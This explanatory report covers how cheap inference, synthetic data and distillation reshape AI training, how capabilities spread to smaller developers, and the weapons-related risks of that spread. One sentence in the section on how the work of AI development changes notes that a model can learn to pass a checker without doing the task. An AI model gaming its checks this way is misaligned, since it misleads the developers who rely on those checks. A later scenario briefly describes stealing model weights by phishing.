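# Cheap inference and synthetic data: effects on AI training, the spread of capabilities, and safety

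## What inference and synthetic data are, and why the cost of one affects the other

Inference means running a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model to produce output, such as an answer, a translation or computer code. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rewritten or selected. Developers used to train language models on text written by people, then run the models to serve users. They now also run models to produce training data for other models, so the price of inference has become part of the price of training data. Researchers disagree about whether this helps smaller developers catch up with the largest ones, and about how far it spreads dangerous abilities.

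### Training a model and running it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a very large body of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

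Post-training turns a pretrained model into a useful one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model as in pretraining, but on example prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the algorithm makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned a reward. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from an automatic check, such as a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

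When someone uses the finished model, its parameters stay fixed. The model reads the prompt, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before its answer, so it produces many more tokens per question.

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token when it runs, and about six when it trains. A small model can therefore write text for a large one using much less computation than the large one needs to train on it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters uses roughly 3.4 billion FLOP to write a token, while a model with 32 billion parameters uses roughly 190 billion to train on that token.

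Outsiders can use a model in two ways. Through an application programming interface (API), they send prompts to the developer's servers and get text back, usually paying by the token, while the developer keeps the parameters. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot then recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

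### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, because the model has to write every rollout before it can be graded. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, writing rollouts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that model. The rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the chips that did the learning were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for them. The paper calls the rollout generator "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment", so anything that makes inference cheaper should make this kind of training cheaper too.

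The Olmo team also ran models on a supercomputer to write training examples and to discard prompts that were too easy to be useful for training. By the paper's estimate, this work emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs together. Pretraining was still by far the largest part of those final runs, using about 1,420 megawatt-hours for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 98 for the reasoning model's own post-training. Cheap inference lowers the cost of generating and filtering training data, but not the cost of pretraining.

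### Natural data and synthetic data

Natural data is text that people wrote, or a recording of something in the world. The usual example is a crawl of the web. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares unfiltered web text, its natural baseline, with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model rephrased and textbook passages that a model wrote from scratch.

Other definitions are broader. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert counts any training data "generated in some part from another AI model" as synthetic, and adds that this is very broad. Under this definition, purely natural data is hard to find. For example, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) trained test models on an even mixture of rewritten and original pages. People wrote the original pages, but a classifier that relied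 on a language model's ratings of educational quality selected them. If selection counts, the original pages are synthetic too.

### Two meanings of distillation

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term has a strict sense and a loose one, and people often switch between them when arguing about who can copy whom.

The strict sense comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to squeeze a large, slow model into a small one that was cheap to run. They trained the student to match all the probabilities that the teacher assigned, including those of wrong answers. A picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, in their example, but that mistake is still many times likelier than taking it for a carrot. The ratios between such small numbers hold much of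 what the teacher has learned about which things resemble which. To bring them out, the researchers softened the probabilities with a "temperature" *T*. If *z*ᵢ is the network's raw score for answer *i*, its probability becomes

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

and a higher *T* gives the unlikely answers more weight.

In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits carried information about 3s.

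Today people mostly use "distillation" for a simpler method, in which they collect a stronger model's written answers and fine-tune a weaker model on them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that "synthetic data" would be the better name. The two methods differ in what the training algorithm minimises at each position in the text. Let *q*(*k*) be the teacher's probability for token *k*, and *p*(*k*) the student's.

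- Strict distillation minimises −Σₖ *q*(*k*) log *p*(*k*), a sum over every token in the vocabulary.
- Loose distillation minimises −log *p*(*k*\*), where *k*\* is the one token that the teacher happened to write. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a machine as the author.

An API normally permits only the loose form of distillation, because the strict form requires the whole list of probabilities, which the API does not supply. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived guide, describes an option that returned at most the five most likely tokens at each position. By comparison, Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's reasoning models, lists token probabilities among the features those models do not support. Lambert notes that closed APIs have also stopped returning the full reasoning that precedes an answer. Matching probabilities token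 by token also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, so strict distillation is done mainly within a single company's family of models. Open weights solve the access problem, because anyone who has them can compute every probability and read every step of reasoning.

### Three cases

The word "synthetic" suggests an imitation of something real. Sometimes that is right.

Some synthetic data consists of web pages that a model has rewritten. Niklaus and colleagues had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical word problems with worked solutions, then used the best of these methods to build a dataset of 486 billion tokens. The wording and layout of such text are synthetic, but most of the facts still come from the original page. The model can lose some of those facts or introduce errors, and a word problem may need figures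 that the page never contained.

By contrast, a model might find a new mathematical proof and write it in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The proof is synthetic by any definition because a machine wrote it, but it does not imitate any existing document. If it passes the check, it is as correct as a human mathematician's proof, however unreliable the model is in general. The check does not show whether the theorem was worth proving or whether its formal statement captures what people meant by it. Finding the proof may also take a long search, in which case the developer pays for many failed attempts to get a few pages of good training data.

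When a model trains on its own graded attempts at a task, it generates the text it learns from. Lambert's phrase "another AI model", read literally, would exclude these attempts, called rollouts, even though they are entirely machine-written. The model could already produce the text, so the only new information is the grade, which comes from outside the model and may be just a pass or a fail for thousands of tokens of work. Researchers call such data on-policy because it comes from the model being trained. Interconnects points out that another model's text cannot replace these rollouts, so a developer has to pay for its own inference. By contrast, one developer can give another a rewritten page or a checked proof as a file.

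### From cheap inference to wider risk

The claim under examination is a chain of four steps:

1. Inference gets cheap.
2. Generating training data becomes routine.
3. More actors can train capable models.
4. The risks of capable models spread with them.

Each step can fail even if the one before it holds, so later sections test them separately. The price of a token may fall while the number of tokens per task rises, leaving the total cost unchanged. Cheaply generated data may be poor training material. The best-known worry is model collapse, a loss of quality and variety over several generations of training on model output. Even with plenty of good data, small developers may still be held back by a lack of chips for pretraining. Capable models do not automatically create risk either. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expected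 dangerous abilities to appear first at the developers that spend most on computing and to reach others later, which would leave time to build defences.

Pilz and colleagues also explain why people draw opposite conclusions from the same falling costs. As chips and methods improve, reaching a given level of performance requires less spending on training computation, so more developers can reach it. They call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which benefits the largest spenders too. They call this the performance effect. Their argument concerns the cost of training, but it also applies to the cost of making data.

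People who expect weaker developers to catch up emphasize access to stronger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distillation needs an existing teacher model and so cannot by itself push past the best models. But it can speed the spread of those models' capabilities, even when their parameters are secret. It can also require little data. A commenter in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, said the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, less than 0.1% of the text in a typical pretraining run, to pass on the skills of its reasoning model R1.

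The opposite view is that the best models make the best data, and that their owners can afford to generate the most of it. When Microsoft announced its Phi-4 model in December 2024, Jesse Hoogland argued that anyone without access to a leading model of that year would struggle to train the next one, and that the gap would probably widen with each round. But access may not require owning the model, since Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate Phi-4's synthetic data, and a paying API customer has access of a sort.

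Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) proposes judging such disputes by whether a technique helps developers with little computing power much more than it helps those with a lot. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. The answer depends partly on how much of the useful data a developer can take from someone else's model and how much it must generate with its own. It also depends on whether leading companies keep selling their best models to anyone, and on how many fields resemble mathematics. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* notes that a computer can check a proof, but validating a claim in experimental science often means running the experiment.

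## How developers use models to make training data

Developers use models to make training data in four main ways. They rewrite existing documents with a model, generate many answers and keep those that pass a check, collect answers from a stronger model, or let the model in training learn from its own graded attempts. Rewritten documents are mostly used in pretraining, and the other kinds of data are mostly used in post-training.

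### Rewriting documents for pretraining

A rewriting pipeline starts from a large collection of natural documents, usually web pages. A program inserts each document into a fixed prompt, sends the prompt to a language model and saves the output as a new training document. FinePhrase, the dataset of rewritten web pages that Niklaus and colleagues built, uses four prompts, so one web page can become four documents. The model that rewrites the pages has only 1.7 billion parameters.

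The table shows what each FinePhrase prompt asks for and what a rewriter might produce from an invented web page that reads: "The harbour ferry runs every 20 minutes from 7 am to 7 pm. A single ticket costs £3 and a book of ten costs £24. Bicycles travel free."

| Format | What the prompt asks for | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problem | A problem based on the document's numbers, with each step of the solution | Ana takes the ferry to work and back five days a week. How much does she save each week by buying a book of ten? She makes 5 × 2 = 10 trips. Ten single tickets cost 10 × £3 = £30, and the book costs £24, so she saves £6. |
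| FAQ | The questions a reader would have, in a logical order, with direct answers | How often does the ferry run? Every 20 minutes between 7 am and 7 pm. Can I bring a bicycle? Yes, at no charge. |
| Table | The main facts as a table, then one question and its answer | Single ticket: £3. Book of ten: £24. Bicycle: free. Which ticket is cheaper per trip? The book, at £2.40. |
| Tutorial | A step-by-step guide that keeps all the essential information | 1. Arrive between 7 am and 7 pm; a ferry leaves every 20 minutes. 2. Buy a single ticket for £3 or a book of ten for £24. 3. Take your bicycle aboard free. |

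Ana and her working week do not come from the page. The rewriter had to invent them to get a problem with several steps.

Rewriting models don't always follow their prompts. When Niklaus and colleagues had their preferred rewriter apply the mathematics prompt to a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams, it produced a question about who Williams was, with a short biography as the "solution". In a sample of 10,000 outputs from that prompt, 23% contained no digits, and 57% of the equations were correct. Qwen 3, a rewriter of about the same size, got 79% of its equations right and nearly always kept to the format, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. Test models still learned more from the preferred rewriter's text, which was sloppier but more varied. Niklaus and colleagues credit the variety, but the preferred rewriter had also been trained on rewriting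 tasks beforehand, which may explain part of the difference.

FinePhrase is meant to be mixed with natural text. For all four formats, test models trained only on rewrites did worse than those trained on the mixture, mainly on tests of everyday common sense and language understanding.

Other developers train the rewriter itself to produce better text. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, used reinforcement learning to reward a small rewriter for three qualities:

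*r* = *r*(quality) + *r*(faithfulness) + 3 × *r*(influence)

A small model produces the quality score by rating the writing on 13 criteria. A rephrased document passes the faithfulness check if it is close enough in meaning to the original, keeps its structure and is at most 1.25 times as long. When the rewriter changes the format, for example into questions and answers, a separate model judges whether the result is faithful to the source.

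The influence score estimates whether the rewrite would help the model being trained. Yu and Xiong measure how well the model predicts the rewrite, train it briefly on a reference set of good examples, and measure again. If the model now predicts the rewrite better, it probably learns related things from the rewrite and the reference set, and the rewrite gets a higher score. Whenever pretraining stops improving the model, Yu and Xiong retrain the rewriter against the current version, generate a new batch of text and resume pretraining. Their runs needed three such rounds.

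Companies already rewrite text on a very large scale. Trinity Large is an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters from the American company Arcee AI. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, another trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, it made up about two fifths of it. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow*, an introduction for non-researchers, puts the synthetic total at more than 10 trillion, but the technical report is more detailed.

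Some recent models depend less on rewriting. The main pretraining mix for Olmo 3, for example, consists of 5.9 trillion tokens of natural data such as web pages, scientific papers and code. Olmo 3's developers used models much more heavily in the later stages of training.

### Generating many answers and keeping those that pass

When a computer can check answers, a developer can have a model try each problem repeatedly and discard the failures, a method called rejection sampling. The computer might compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, check a proof with Lean, or run unit tests, which compare the results of code on chosen inputs with the expected results. The developer then uses the answers that pass as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

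Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used this method for programming. They took problems from public collections and had QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write up to 16 answers to each. They kept the answers that passed tests written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which gave them about 467,000 training examples. Because a model also wrote the tests, a bad test could reject a correct program or accept a faulty one.

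If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Rejection sampling works well on problems that the model sometimes solves and poorly on those it almost never solves. If the model's success rate on a problem is 10%, 16 attempts yield at least one correct answer about 81% of the time, but at 0.1% the chance is less than 2%. Each correct answer takes 1/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the success rate, so the developer pays for ten attempts at the higher rate and a thousand at the lower. Rejection sampling also collects more correct answers to easy problems than to hard ones unless the developer limits the number per problem.

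The quality of the training data depends as much on how answers are checked as on the model that writes them. If a developer checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number becomes a training example. Lean avoids this problem, but few subjects have a comparable tool. For prompts with precise instructions, the Olmo team used a separate program to check each kind of instruction. A program can easily check a requirement such as word count, but it cannot easily tell whether an essay is interesting.

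A developer can also do all this with its own model. It fine-tunes the model on the model's successful answers, samples new answers from the improved version, and repeats. This uses a lot of computation but doesn't require a stronger model.

### Collecting answers from a teacher

For many prompts, such as a request for advice, no program can check the answer, so the developer has to rely on the teacher's answers and filter out obvious faults. This can take a lot of data. Ettinger and colleagues made about 2.25 million examples for the larger of their reasoning models, and Interconnects puts the set's size at 20 billion tokens. That would average roughly 9,000 tokens per example, because most answers include the teacher's long reasoning. The set is still about a third of 1% of the size of the main pretraining mix.

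The team first gathered prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with chatbots, and from public sets of mathematics, science and programming problems. QwQ-32B answered the mathematics and programming prompts, and DeepSeek's R1 answered the chat and safety prompts.

Filters then removed answers with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or excessive repetition. They also removed answers that named other AI developers, since a student model can learn to give its teacher's name as its own. The team removed some or all of the prompts on irrelevant topics, such as requests for images that the model could not draw, and removed examples that overlapped too much with the tests they planned to use, because the model could otherwise score well by remembering the answers.

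To choose the mix, the team trained trial models, each on 100,000 basic examples plus up to 100,000 from a single source. Most sources improved some skills, but some weakened others, so the final mix was a compromise. Examples of precise instruction-following raised the score on one test of that skill from 36 to 70 but lowered a programming score from 35 to 25.

Much of the Olmo set was already public. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project on data for reasoning models, covers the same stages: finding questions, filtering them, sampling several answers to each from a teacher, filtering the answers and comparing teachers. About 940,000 of the Olmo examples use prompts from the project's third dataset. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues kept 16 answers per problem and reran the teacher only where its reasoning had been cut off. Once someone has published a teacher's answers, other developers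 can train on them without running the teacher.

The strongest available model is not always the best teacher. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that the Olmo and OpenThoughts teams struggled to update their recipes with the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. Ettinger and colleagues found that training their fine-tuned model further on answers from Qwen3 32B, another capable model, made it worse.

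Olmo's developers also used those answers for direct preference optimisation. They paired each one with an answer from a model of 0.6 billion parameters, then trained Olmo to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. This improved Olmo where imitation had failed, because the worse answers provided examples of what to avoid.

### Learning from rollouts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers supply problems and a checker but no answers, and the model being trained attempts each problem several times. Developers usually do this near the end of post-training, after fine-tuning has taught the model enough to succeed sometimes.

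If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass, the average score is 0.25, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average. Each pass gets a weight of 0.75, which makes that attempt more probable, and each fail gets −0.25, which makes it less probable. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups from training. A problem is therefore useful only while the model passes on some attempts and fails on others, so developers have to find harder problems as the model improves.

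The data also goes out of date quickly. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used each batch of rollouts for a single model update and then discarded it, because the model had changed and the next update required new rollouts. By contrast, developers can use a fine-tuning set for years to train many models.

Rollouts can involve taking actions as well as writing text. A model learning to fix software has to open files, change code, run it and respond to the results. It needs a task environment to do this in, such as a copy of a software project that it can safely break, with tests to check whether it fixed the fault. Each rollout takes time to run the environment as well as computation to run the model.

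Rollouts used most of the energy in the larger Olmo reasoning model's own post-training, and they also produced a lot of text. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning processed about 18.7 billion tokens for this model, nearly as many as the entire fine-tuning set contained. For the version that answers without long reasoning, it processed only 564 million.

### Scoring the student's own work

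A pass or fail does not show which parts of a long rollout helped. A teacher's written answer gives a target for every token, but it shows the student only situations that the teacher got into. A student that makes a mistake the teacher never makes has no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation combines the student's own rollouts with guidance at every token:

1. The student writes an answer.
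2. The teacher reads it and computes, at each position, how probable it would have found each possible next token.
3. The algorithm adjusts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

As before, let *p*(*k*) be the student's probability for token *k* and *q*(*k*) the teacher's. At each position, the algorithm minimises

Σₖ *p*(*k*) log(*p*(*k*)/*q*(*k*))

Strict distillation weights each token by the teacher's probability, whereas this method weights it by the student's. The penalty is therefore largest for tokens that the student generates often but to which the teacher assigns a low probability. A simpler version scores only the token *y* that the student generated, using log *q*(*y*) − log *p*(*y*), where *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* is the student's. If the student gave that token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is about −2.3, and the algorithm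 makes the student less likely to generate it.

The teacher doesn't have to generate any text, and it can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. In Ma and colleagues' system, this step added almost no time. But the student has to generate new text throughout training, and *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that tasks with actions also require a live environment. Training on a teacher's recorded attempts avoids both requirements.

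Ma and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Xiaomi, aim to combine the skills of several teachers in one model. They first fine-tune a general model, then make copies and train each copy by reinforcement learning in a single field, such as mathematics or software engineering. These copies are the teachers. The general model then answers prompts from every field, and the teacher in each field scores its answers.

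On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is the general model's starting performance and 1 is the specialists' performance. Reinforcement learning on all the fields together scored 0.88, fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers 0.82, and training on one field after another 0.78. Training new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the resulting model and repeating the process raised the score to 0.99. When the method was used on a Xiaomi model with 309 billion parameters, the combined model matched or beat the specialists on five of seven tests.

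The researchers then replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model, Qwen3-235B. The student scored 46% and 52% on two mathematics competitions, compared with 51% and 65% with the original specialist. It had gained almost nothing from the stronger teacher. In a variant that compared the 64 most likely tokens at each position, training broke down and both scores fell below 1%. The large model had assigned much lower probabilities to the student's text from the start, which pushed the student away from its usual outputs without giving it workable alternatives. The experiment changed only the teacher, so other settings might have suited the larger model better. But it shows that a developer cannot simply replace a specialist trained from its own model with the strongest model available.

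The multi-teacher method spread quickly in 2026. *P²-MOPD* (2026) cites technical reports from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Moonshot's Kimi team as examples of its use. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that combines five specialists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combines two, one for reasoning and acting and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), Nvidia also trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with an earlier version of the student as the teacher in fields without a specialist, so that the student would keep its existing abilities.

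It is less clear whether the method is the best one. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned training on the teachers' own text worked just as well, and directly combining the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. In Ma and colleagues' test, a plain average of the parameters scored 0.33 and a more careful combination scored 0.86, so the comparison depends heavily on how well researchers carry out the alternatives.

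### How the work of AI development changes

These methods shift much of the work of making data from collecting it to generating it. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate data. Interconnects calls synthetic data "arguably the single most useful method" researchers use to improve models day to day. Synthetic data often comes from using a model to clean and refine existing material, which takes a lot of computation to produce a small amount of good text.

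People also write fewer of the answers and more of the prompts and checkers used to produce and test them. Lambert considers good prompts often the hardest part of a fine-tuning set to obtain, especially when each needs a carefully designed environment for later reinforcement learning. Checkers need as much care, because a model that finds a way to pass without doing the task will learn to do that instead. When Niklaus and colleagues used models to rewrite text, the choice of prompt affected their results more than the size of the model did.

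Training has also become a series of rounds in which a team generates data, trains a model, finds its weaknesses and generates more data, sometimes with the new model. Excluding data generation, experiments and failed runs took 82% of the computation used to develop Olmo 3, compared with about half in the team's earlier study of models with simpler training. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, each of which needs its own trials. Training separate specialist models makes these rounds easier to organise. Different teams can work on mathematics and software at the same time, and if one run fails, only that team has to start again.

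Developers still buy a lot of human work. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay experts in fields like medicine, finance and mathematics to solve problems and write down their reasoning. This is also a kind of distillation, with people as the teachers. A developer that trains on another company's model may get some of that expertise second-hand, for far less money and without having to recruit and manage the experts. This suggests that access to the other company's model is more convenient than necessary, since a developer that lost it could hire experts instead. Hiring them would be slower and more expensive, but would also work in fields where no model is yet good enough to teach.

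People also supply the natural documents that rewriters start from and many of the questions that teachers answer, and they decide what counts as a good result. The Olmo team chose between versions of its model using both benchmark scores and "vibe tests", in which it tried the versions on its own questions. The team also had to decide which of a teacher's habits to keep out of the student, and one of its filters removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

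## The case that cheap data generation helps weaker developers catch up

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. A few weeks earlier, Hoogland had expected the leaders' advantage to grow, but now saw "proliferation by default". A model with only 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's answers, beat GPT-4o on several hard mathematics tests. Hoogland wrote that if advanced abilities fit into models that run on ordinary hardware, governments can no longer control who has them by restricting chips.

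People who hold this view argue that reaching a given capability keeps getting cheaper, that developers can reuse a good answer many times, and that they can buy a model's output instead of owning chips. They also argue that an open-weight teacher model can save developers much of the work of collecting data and still produce a model close enough to the best models for many purposes.

### A given capability gets cheaper

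Training a program to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. The computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, and better methods halved the computation needed for that image test about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Together, these rates would cut the price roughly 160-fold in four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall. Language models have also become cheaper to train. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

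Synthetic data can also lower costs. In a July 2024 post that Simon Willison reproduced, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that models had to get larger before they could get smaller, because web text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts to memorise, and developers need large models to rewrite it into a form that teaches small models well. Karpathy called this a "staircase of improvement", in which each model helps generate the training data for the next. The large model is expensive, but every later developer who obtains its data benefits.

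Meanwhile, the price of reaching a new frontier has risen. *Is the cat out of the bag?*, an essay on who knows how to build advanced AI, cites work from 2024 showing both trends. It also roughly ranks the causes of spread by size, putting theft, leaks and deliberate releases of trained models first, then distillation through APIs, then cheaper computing.

### One answer, many uses

Distillation appeals to Chinese teams that are short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to an expensive query, a former Alibaba engineer explained in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. An American model answers a difficult question once, and the team can keep the answer and train on it repeatedly.

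If a set of answers costs *c* and a developer trains *n* models on it, the data costs *c*/*n* per model. For example, a team that pays $5,000 for 100,000 answers and uses them to train 20 trial models and 5 finished ones spends $200 per model on data. Rollouts don't offer this saving because they go out of date too quickly. Translation can also turn purchased answers into more training examples. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper model translate them, and got 10,750 examples in two languages.

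A stored answer never gets better, though. A developer that wants to keep up with improving teachers has to go back and buy more.

### Renting a model instead of owning chips

In Interconnects, Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". A developer who buys tokens through an API is using someone else's chips and paying as it goes, whereas a large research cluster requires a very large financial commitment. The developer also gets some of what the seller's model learned in training, which chips alone cannot supply.

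Lambert's team did much the same for Olmo 3. It generated data on a public supercomputer and with research credits for Microsoft's cloud, because it lacked equivalent chips and didn't really have the cash to buy them. Some Chinese companies, by contrast, have more money than they can spend on chips. Lambert thinks it is far easier for them to get access to an API that bans them than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up.

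This only works for data that another model can write. A developer still has to own or rent chips for pretraining and for its own rollouts.

### Close to the best may be enough

Ozzie Gooen argued that synthetic data might help developers without a leading model, in reply to Hoogland's claim that they would struggle to train the next one. Without synthetic data, Gooen wrote, a developer has to scrape large parts of the web and manage a lot of storage, either illegally or after complex negotiations. Gooen thought it would be very useful to train a nearly leading model on synthetic data alone, for instance from an open model, because even if the result fell short of the best models, it could be good enough for many uses.

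Hoogland agreed that the original claim had been too restrictive. Hoogland now thought the bottleneck would shift from scraping and storing data to running lots of inference. This would help some developers and hurt others, and who benefited would not depend strictly on who was leading.

The approach Gooen described would be useful if it worked, but so far it works only in part. The FinePhrase rewrites, for example, started from web pages and still had to be mixed with natural text. But a small developer can often skip the scraping anyway, because some projects, including Olmo, release their training data and code along with the weights (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

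Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. Whether that gap matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, beyond which a better model is of little extra use. For example, a device that responds to a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a model that understands rarer words. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, others can catch up. But second best may be worth very little in a contest such as trading, where a program slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit.

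### Three developers and two dangerous capabilities

Pilz and colleagues model falling costs with two functions. One, *f*ₕ, converts dollars into computation, and the other, *f*ₐ, converts computation into performance. A developer that invests *i* dollars in training gets performance

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Better chips raise *f*ₕ over time, and better methods raise *f*ₐ. Together, these improvements produce the access effect (the same performance for less money) and the performance effect (more performance for the same money).

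Here is an example with invented figures. Efficiency rises tenfold every two years. A frontier company spends $1 billion on each training run, a mid-sized company $100 million and a university group $1 million. In 2030, a model with dangerous capability X costs $1 billion to train, and one with the more dangerous capability Y costs $10 billion.

| Developer | Spending per run | Reaches X | Reaches Y |
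|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | $1 billion | 2030 | 2032 |
| Mid-sized company | $100 million | 2032 | 2034 |
| University group | $1 million | 2036 | 2038 |

Both dangers appear first at the frontier company and spread later. By the time the mid-sized company has X, the frontier company has Y. If *R* is the ratio between two developers' budgets and *g* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, the poorer developer's delay in years is

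log *R* / log *g*

With *g* at about 3.16, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget lags by two years, and one with a thousandth lags by six. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period". They want governments and leading developers to use this period to test for dangers and build defences.

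Cheap synthetic data shortens the delay only if it helps the followers more than the leader. Suppose the mid-sized company can train on the outputs of the frontier company's model, which is called distillation, and this cuts its costs by a factor of 3.16. It now reaches X in 2031, a year sooner. It still comes second, because it needs the frontier company's model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation works roughly like this in practice, shrinking a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. It also guesses that the savings are much bigger for a developer that wants only a narrow skill.

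The basic model also assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements in efficiency, and that developers can use only AI models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Dropping the last one changes the example most. If the frontier company publishes the weights of its first model with X, the university group can run that model in 2030 instead of waiting until 2036. If the company sells access through an API, the group can use X just as early, but the company can charge for it and block misuse.

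Some dangers could also start with smaller developers. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could matter for biological weapons, and a much smaller laboratory could afford to build one.

### What falling costs mean for weapons

Felix Choussat takes this reasoning further in *How powerful AI gets cheap* (2025). The main example is an AI that gives expert scientific advice, including the kind that someone making a biological weapon would need. Choussat borrows an estimate that 10³⁵ FLOP would train a model whose scientific papers are indistinguishable from a human expert's. Choussat estimates that the effective computation a dollar buys roughly triples each year, so a frontier developer could afford the training run by the early 2030s. The cost would probably fall to single-digit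 millions of dollars by the end of that decade. At that rate, a $10 billion run would cost less than $5 million seven years later.

The starting figure is much less certain. Choussat calls it an upper bound, since better methods should need far less computation, and a model could give dangerous help long before it could write papers that fool people.

Choussat also expects cheaper training to make theft easier. A trained model is a file that fits on a thumb drive, and every new company that can afford to train one is another target. In one scenario, a start-up in 2035 raises $110 million to build an AI biologist for drug discovery. Thieves trick an executive into giving up a password, then copy the weights and sell them. Eventually one of the buyers posts them online.

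Choussat compares the spread of AI to that of cryptography. The American government could control encryption while it required special machines or expensive mainframes, but lost that control once personal computers could encrypt. This turned out well because encryption mostly protects people. Choussat doubts the spread of AI would be as benign, and thinks secrecy and chip controls can only delay it.

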